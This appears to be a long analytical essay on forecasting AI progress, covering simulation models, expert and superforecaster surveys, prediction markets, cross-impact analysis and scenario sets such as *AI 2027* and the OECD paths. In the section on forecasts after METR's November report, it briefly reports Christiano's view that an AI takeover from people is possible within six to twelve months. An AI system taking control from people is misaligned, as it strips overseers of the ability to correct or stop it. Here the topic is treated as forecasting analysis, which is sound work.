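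Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50 per cent. Small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when such milestones arrive, and measurements of that rate are noisy. Mowshowitz also thinks forecasters should have taken the companies' own accounts of their progress seriously months earlier, which would mean that part of the November revision was a late response to evidence that was already available.

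### What a simulation adds when its parameters are guesses

A simulation can't give a more reliable date than its inputs allow. Running a model thousands of times shows what the forecasters' guesses imply, but the spread of results will be too narrow if they have misjudged a range or left out a mechanism. In December 2025, Lifland gave full coding automation a 10 per cent chance of arriving by mid-2027. Eleven months later, Lifland thought AI would probably be doing all AI research by the end of 2027, a harder milestone than automating coding.

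The main benefit of a simulation is that it makes intermediate predictions that can be checked early. A forecaster who predicts only that AI research will be automated in 2030 learns little from events in 2026. The AI Futures Model also predicted how much AI would be speeding up progress in November 2026, so METR's estimate showed within three months that something in the model was probably wrong. A curve fitted to the ECI could have shown that scores were rising unusually fast, but not that AI's contribution was larger than expected.

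Simulations can also show which measurements would be most useful. In METR's model, better data on β and on the speed of automation would narrow the forecast far more than a better estimate of labour's weight. But that ranking assumes the model's parameter ranges are right, and labour's weight matters a great deal for estimating how much AI has already sped up research. A tenfold labour uplift makes research 1.6 times as fast if labour's exponent is 0.21, and 3.2 times as fast if it is 0.5, the value Cotra uses.

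When forecasters have to guess the parameters, it makes sense to compare models with different structures and judge them by how well they predict quantities such as uplift and the pace of progress. The filtered AI Futures Model can soon be tested this way. Half of its surviving runs reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, whereas in METR's model, people still do a substantial part of AI research at that date.

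## Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and markets

People can weigh causes that nobody has written into a simulation's equations, such as a new law, nervous investors or a training method that doesn't exist yet. Organisers of forecasting surveys usually ask each participant for a probability, or a best guess with a range around it, and for written reasons. They then report the median answer, which a few extreme views hardly affect but which doesn't show the reasoning behind the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes panellists who made similar forecasts about AI companies for different reasons. Some attributed high valuations to a bubble, and others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue.

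Many surveys compare specialists with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting events across many subjects. Some superforecasters ranked in the top 2 per cent of a multi-year tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's forecasts from 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear and pandemic risks. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

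### The pilot on a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether automated research would make AI progress three times as fast. The question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in total, and matching that in two years would require growth of a thousandfold a year.

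The experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent, and the superforecasters gave 8 per cent. Both groups thought that post-training, the stage that includes reasoning training, was the most likely source of such a jump, and that a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

METR also asked for forecasts that assumed AI had reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5 and 18 per cent. METR concluded that seeing this would resolve most of the disagreement, though nearly all the change was in the superforecasters' forecasts. Assuming that AI beat people on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long machine learning tasks, changed the forecasts little in either group, because many participants already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study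 thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. With so few participants, one or two different answers could have changed any of these medians noticeably.

The question also counts acceleration from any cause. On the ECI, models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, so six years at that pace would add 36 points. Two years at the reasoning models' 14 points a year would add 28, and two years at Anthropic's recent 29 would add 58. The conversion is rough because the question relied on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge the models' economic value. But it suggests that the shift to reasoning training, in which AI systems doing research played little part, could account for much of the threefold acceleration. A "yes" would therefore be weaker evidence of feedback than it seems.

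The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. They considered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18 per cent, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Most experts thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI, but superforecasters were split. The superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

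### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute also runs a much larger survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes a panel of computer scientists, economists, other specialists, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's most recent forecasts of AGI, from a survey in April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

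The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, a forecaster with exactly these views would give AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and a 50 per cent chance by about 2057. The superforecasters' conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

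Some of the panel's short-term forecasts went out of date almost immediately. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

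A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in that time implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original trend. At the faster rate since 2023, a doubling every 129 days, the horizon would have reached about 5.9 hours by the end of December. It would reach eight hours early in 2027, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030 and the median member of the public until 2037. These forecasts were too low even compared with an extrapolation that assumes no further acceleration.

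They had made a similar mistake the previous winter with LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent on its hardest problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within weeks of the survey closing. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

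### How the wording changes the answer

Survey results differ partly because the questions differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23 per cent if they expected that share of the panel to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording of its report.

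Surveys of AI researchers have produced even larger effects. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50 per cent chance that they would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. A forecaster who cites either date as the field's view is relying on an arbitrary choice of wording.

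Forecasts about mathematics need the same care. Among more than 1,000 researchers who answered a survey in December 2024, the median date for AI solving a long-unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Experts on the LEAP panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would help solve one by 2040. Helping to solve a problem is easier than solving it, but the panel also answered later and included other kinds of experts. Both groups expected far slower progress than the proofs of autumn 2026 showed.

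### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

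The table gives some of the examples. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
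| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most panellists' but still far too low. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 97 per cent for 2030, and models came close to that more than three years early. Todd did better on the 80 per cent time horizon, forecasting six hours for the end of 2026 when most people expected three.

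The *AI 2027* scenario was among the most accurate forecasts, even though many readers had thought it extreme. According to Todd, events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of this pace from 65 to about 75 per cent in July as more data came in. The scenario did, however, underestimate revenue.

The score sheet is limited evidence about forecasting skill because Todd chose the examples and scored many of them informally. The questions also share causes. One advance in reasoning training can raise scores in both mathematics and programming, so five misses in the same direction are much weaker evidence than five independent ones. The errors were not all in the same direction, either. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in frontier AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters rightly expected little effect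 on GDP or employment by now.

### Whether forecasters neglected feedback

The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that forecasters underestimated progress because they left out AI's growing contribution to its own development. FrontierMath scores had already reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025, more than a year ahead of Todd's forecast. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and that AI became the dominant cause only later.

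Todd gives two more ordinary reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles from 2 to 4 per cent and keeps doubling, three more steps take it to about 32, but someone who adds two percentage points each time expects only 10. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and then forecast more accurately, which suggests that they explain much of the earlier error. Todd also admits giving too little weight to further acceleration.

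Superforecasters may have relied on base rates that no longer applied. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. That is close to the historical rate of about 4 per cent a year, but that rate comes from people working without AI tools. Some experts Alexander consulted don't think AI forecasting has a special problem.

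Faster spending is a weaker explanation for the benchmark misses. The LEAP experts expected the world's largest data centres to grow modestly, from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, or about 17 per cent a year. If they expected AI companies' compute to grow as slowly, that would have held down their capability forecasts. But capability progress sped up in 2024 without a matching rise in the growth of compute, so even forecasters who predicted spending perfectly would have missed the acceleration.

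Feedback that forecasts left out matters more for what happened in 2026, but including it did not guarantee accuracy. The AI Futures Project built its model around feedback and still underestimated how strong the feedback was.

### Forecasts after METR's November report

METR's report led some forecasters to shorten their timelines considerably. Kokotajlo, who in August had given a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, joined Lifland and their other colleagues in expecting one in 2027. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, went further: he expects very rapid progress soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants development to pause.

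These people are forecasting different events, so their dates are hard to compare directly.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takes control from people | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Slightly under 50% in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
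| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Median LEAP expert, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Christiano's forecast requires the most assumptions, because a takeover depends on whether people lose control of AI systems, as well as on what those systems can do. Patel's argument rests partly on AI's rapid progress in mathematics. The LEAP figure predates that autumn's proofs and METR's report, so it doesn't show what the same experts think now.

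Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed down. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a possibility.

In late November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, but had a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil expects software gains to run out without more compute and data. If they do, progress will depend on slower work such as building chips and collecting data from the rest of the economy.

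Among other sceptics, Tadepalli suspects that extra compute for experiments caused some of Anthropic's speed-up, and Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real research. Economists tend to accept more of the technical progress but expect it to affect jobs more slowly. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* lists their reasons as slow adoption, bottlenecks within organisations and the need for complementary investment. The economists could therefore be right about employment in 2030 even if an AI system surpassed every researcher in 2027.

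I give these technical objections more weight than the panel's older dates because each concerns something developers could measure, such as how much compute their experiments used.

### Conditional questions and better-funded markets

Almost all short-timeline forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but whether anyone does is a political question. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people who predict capabilities well have a worse record on politics, the economy and culture. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots, agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its political and cultural predictions failed. With a conditional question, capability forecasters can estimate what AI will do if governments don't intervene, and someone else can estimate whether governments will.

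Prediction markets are one way to collect such estimates. A trader buys a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies roughly a 40 per cent chance. Prices are generally more accurate when there are more traders. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that the largest public markets handle billions of dollars a month.

Long-term questions attract too little of this money. *How AI will save prediction markets* points out that a skilled trader won't tie up funds for a year to earn 5 per cent when government bonds pay 6. The problem grows over longer periods. Suppose an event four years away has a true probability of 40 per cent. Because $1 in bonds would grow to $1.26 in that time, a trader who knows the true probability beats bonds by buying only if the price is below about 32 cents, and by betting against the event only if it is above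 about 52. A wrong price between those two can persist because the trader would earn more from bonds than from correcting it.

Paying interest on traders' deposits would remove most of this gap, and a sponsor could also subsidise trading to reward people for their information. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* calls for properly funded markets to address the dispute between those who expect AI to displace workers rapidly and those who expect it to spread slowly. Sponsors are hard to find because everyone can read the price without paying for it. Market prices also lack the reasons that panellists give in their written answers.

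Conditional markets need even more money, because the exchange must refund every trade if the condition isn't met, but they could still be worth the cost for AI forecasting. Traders might bet in one market on how far the best ECI score will rise in 2028 if training compute less than doubles that year, and in another on how far it will rise if compute more than triples. Similar prices in the two markets would suggest that traders expect better algorithms to make up for slower growth in compute.

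Conditional forecasts would not prove causation because, as Alexander explains, they can reflect a common cause. Compute might grow slowly because disappointing models had frightened investors, in which case slow progress would have caused the chip shortage rather than the reverse. Forecasters can reduce this problem by adding conditions, such as that revenue has kept growing. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but an AI forecaster could forecast them all cheaply.

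AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse on conditional ones. To test causal forecasts, its researchers use *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and continue playing. Nobody can replay the AI industry with fewer chips, so forecasters' skill in the game will be only indirect evidence of how well they can separate the effects of compute and automated research.

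## Scenarios that follow several possible paths

A conditional market still needs traders who can price each condition. Planners who think nobody can defend such probabilities often write scenarios instead. A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way events could unfold. Planners usually write several to check whether a policy would work in each. Feedback strengthens the case for scenarios. Genewein and colleagues point out that when growth is exponential or faster, the range of outcomes widens so quickly that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

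The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes a typical method. For an earlier set of scenarios in 2023, the office consulted more than 70 experts and chose five factors that were both important and uncertain: AI capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each factor give 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible or incoherent ones, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The 2026 set uses the same approach but treats job losses as a sixth factor.

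The experts didn't choose the most probable combinations, so the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't indicate how likely that kind is. For example, AI progress takes off in one of the office's five scenarios, but that doesn't mean a take-off has a 20 per cent chance of happening.

### How one event changes the chance of another

Cross-impact analysis is a quantitative method for working out which events belong in the same scenario. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966, and Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* that they first used it in a game called *Future*. Each card named an event and its probability. Players rolled a die to see whether the event happened, and if it did, they changed the probabilities of other events as listed on the back of the card. A 1968 computer version played the game many times and counted how often each event occurred.

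An example with two events shows why this matters. Event A is AI doubling the pace of algorithm research by a certain date, and event B is AI surpassing the best human AI researchers within the following two years. Suppose A has a 40 per cent chance, and B has a 50 per cent chance if A happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. The overall chance of B is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26 per cent. The last column of the table shows what a forecaster would get by treating the events as independent.

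| Outcome | With cross-impact | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 20% | 10.4% |
| Only A happens | 20% | 29.6% |
| Only B happens | 6% | 15.6% |
| Neither happens | 54% | 44.4% |

A forecaster who assumes the events are independent gets the chance of each one right but underestimates the chance that everything speeds up and the chance that nothing does.

The same arithmetic can expose contradictions in experts' estimates. If A has a 40 per cent chance and B 26 per cent, B's chance given A can't be more than 0.26/0.40, or 65 per cent. An estimate of 80 per cent would imply that both events happen in 32 per cent of cases, more often than B itself happens. Gordon thinks one of the method's main benefits is what experts learn from resolving such conflicts.

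Like prices in conditional markets, these probabilities don't show what causes what. Learning that B has happened raises the chance that A happened from 40 to 77 per cent (0.20/0.26), although B comes later and can't have caused A. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes cross-impact analysis as a way to find correlations and causal mapping as the tool for causes. To represent a feedback loop, forecasters need to date the events. For example, higher AI revenue in 2027 might make a very large training run in 2028 more likely, and that run might make higher revenue in 2029 more likely.

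The number of judgements also grows quickly. Analysts must estimate *n*² − *n* effects for *n* events, so ten events require 90 estimates and forty require 1,560. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses a variant that needs no probabilities. Analysts score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, given the states of all the others.

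Suppose strong AI help with research speeds up growth in compute by raising revenue, and fast growth in compute strengthens AI help in turn. Suppose also that weak help and slow growth reinforce each other. Then the only consistent scenarios are strong help with fast growth and weak help with slow growth. A median forecast might fall between these scenarios and match neither. Adding a third factor, such as a chip shortage, could make a mixed scenario consistent, so the result depends heavily on which factors the analysts include.

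### One detailed path

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a single path. Its authors wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They later added a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies and respond to one another's moves.

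AI-driven research moves the story forward. Once AI systems are good enough at AI research, they overcome their remaining weaknesses faster than people could. They gain the ability to learn from little data only after the intelligence explosion has begun, although many sceptics regard that ability as a precondition for one. The group developed its numerical forecasts alongside the story, so the story isn't simply what the models produced.

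Readers disagreed about what kind of work *AI 2027* was. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, recommends reading it both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction meant to convert the reader. Manuel, who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered it the best-researched account of the kind of risk it describes. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander regrets that many people missed the supporting forecasts, which he thinks turn a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution. Jasmine Sun introduced her interview with Kokotajlo by describing scenario writing as a method for both truth-seeking and advocacy. These aims can conflict, since an author who wants to persuade has a reason to add vivid detail whether or not the evidence supports it.

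### Slower and faster paths in official sets

In February 2026, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It describes four paths based on interviews, published research and trends up to October 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a shorter version of them. For each path, the table gives the length of software task that AI completes half the time in mid-2030, and AI's role in developing AI.

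| Path | Growth in task length | Mid-2030 | AI's part in AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours | May bring no meaningful gain in developers' productivity |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | May bring limited gains |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Not a main driver |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Over a month | Contributes more and more, alongside scaling and new methods |

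The paper's other figures imply that these days are 24 hours long, so the 24 days are about 580 hours, or three and a half months of full-time work. The text for that path, however, describes tasks of roughly one month. The difference is even larger for "over a month". If the first doubling takes seven months, the accelerating rule gives a horizon of more than 40 years of full-time work by mid-2030.

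Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, because they found too little evidence to rule out any of the paths. The experts they consulted mostly expected progress to slow or continue, though some thought acceleration plausible. The paper cites conflicting evidence on whether AI helps with research. Developers in a trial at three companies completed 26 per cent more tasks with AI, but Becker and colleagues found a slowdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published nine months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, describes the empirical understanding of this feedback between AI and research as minimal.

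Each OECD path has a historical analogue. The analogue for acceleration is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell superexponentially between 2000 and 2020. This improvement came from new sequencing methods, not from sequencing machines designing their successors, so the example shows that progress in a technology can accelerate but is not evidence for the feedback loop.

The Government Office for Science includes automated research in all five of its scenarios. In the two slow scenarios, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. In the two middle ones, AI automates a large share of the research, but shortages of compute and good data reduce the returns. In the fastest, automated research leads to rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These scenarios are closer to the growth models than the OECD's are, because a large share of research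 can be automated without causing an explosion.

### Persuasive details, misleading dates and missing paths

Each detail an author adds to a story can only lower the probability that the whole story comes true. If a path has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of the full path is 11 per cent. Yet readers often find a more detailed story more likely. In a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in American-Soviet relations, and another group estimated the probability of a break for any reason. The first group gave the higher estimate.

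Defenders of detailed scenarios can reply that connected steps lower a scenario's probability less than independent ones do, as in the two-event example. They also value detail as a test of reasoning. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. An abstract proposal can leave out who acts, when, and what their rivals do in the meantime. Detail also let Lifland and Kokotajlo grade their own scenario against events. These are good reasons to write a detailed path, but they don't make that path likely.

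Readers can also mistake the date in a scenario for a prediction. Suppose a milestone has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in each later year. A story set in 2027 uses the most likely year, yet there is an 80 per cent chance that the milestone arrives later or never. Readers of *AI 2027* had some reason to treat its date as a prediction, since its authors called the scenario their "best guess" and later a "descriptive forecast". They have also revised their own dates several times. An author can reduce the confusion by printing the full range of dates beside the story.

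Using several scenarios avoids fixing attention on one date, but the real path may not be among them. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, chosen partly for being thought-provoking. The Government Office for Science gives its fastest scenario the lowest score for security, so a planner who uses only these scenarios won't consider a take-off with well-controlled systems. It also left out the combination of high capability and low adoption, though it acknowledges that the two could coexist.

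The OECD's main paths assume that different capabilities keep improving at roughly their present relative rates, so none has narrow capabilities accelerating while broad ones lag, which Cunningham and colleagues' model allows. The closest is a variant of the stalling path in which AI gets better at limited tasks, such as coding and mathematics, but can't apply those skills elsewhere. Hobbs and colleagues say their set is not exhaustive. The usual argument for relying on such a set is that a plan that works on several very different paths has a better chance on an unlisted one. This is more reasonable if the unlisted path lies between the others than if it combines their features in a new way.

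### Telling the paths apart

Some of the OECD's figures were out of date almost immediately. In February 2026, the OECD published a task length of 4 hours as the stalling path's value for 2030, but the Government Office for Science cites 12 hours for that same month. Claude Mythos Preview reached an estimated 17.4 hours in April. If the task length has doubled every 129 days since then, it passed the slowing path's 2030 value in October 2026 and will pass the continuing path's early in 2028. This is evidence against the OECD's figures, but progress could still plateau at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues themselves mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stop.

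Capability scores can also diverge too late to help forecasters tell the paths apart. In both of the British office's slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, so scores in 2027 could look much the same as in the faster ones. Forecasters can get earlier warning by tracking the causes of a slowdown. In one slow scenario, compute, data and the limits of current methods hold progress back, and in the other, a geopolitical conflict disrupts chip supplies. Chip deliveries, compute prices and investment might show either problem before test scores do. For the fastest path, the most informative indicator is how much AI adds to research.

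Forecasters should decide in advance how each observation would change their forecasts. At a workshop described in *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*, participants wrote five-stage scenarios ending in superintelligence. They then discussed how their median date for superintelligence would change if one of the scenarios came true up to a given stage.

An indicator can favour one path over another even if nobody has given the paths probabilities. Suppose forecasters agree that AI has a 50 per cent chance of doubling a leading company's pace of progress by a certain date on the accelerating path, and a 10 per cent chance on the continuing path. If the doubling happens by then, the odds of acceleration relative to continuation are multiplied by five, whatever they were before.

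Measurement errors weaken the evidence. If an evaluator always detects a doubling caused by AI but also has a 20 per cent chance of reporting one when there is none, the chance of a report is 60 per cent on the accelerating path and 28 per cent on the continuing one. A report then multiplies the odds of the accelerating path over the continuing one by only about two. METR's finding at Anthropic is an observation of this kind, so how far it should move a forecaster towards the accelerating path depends largely on how likely METR was to report a doubling caused by AI if there was none.
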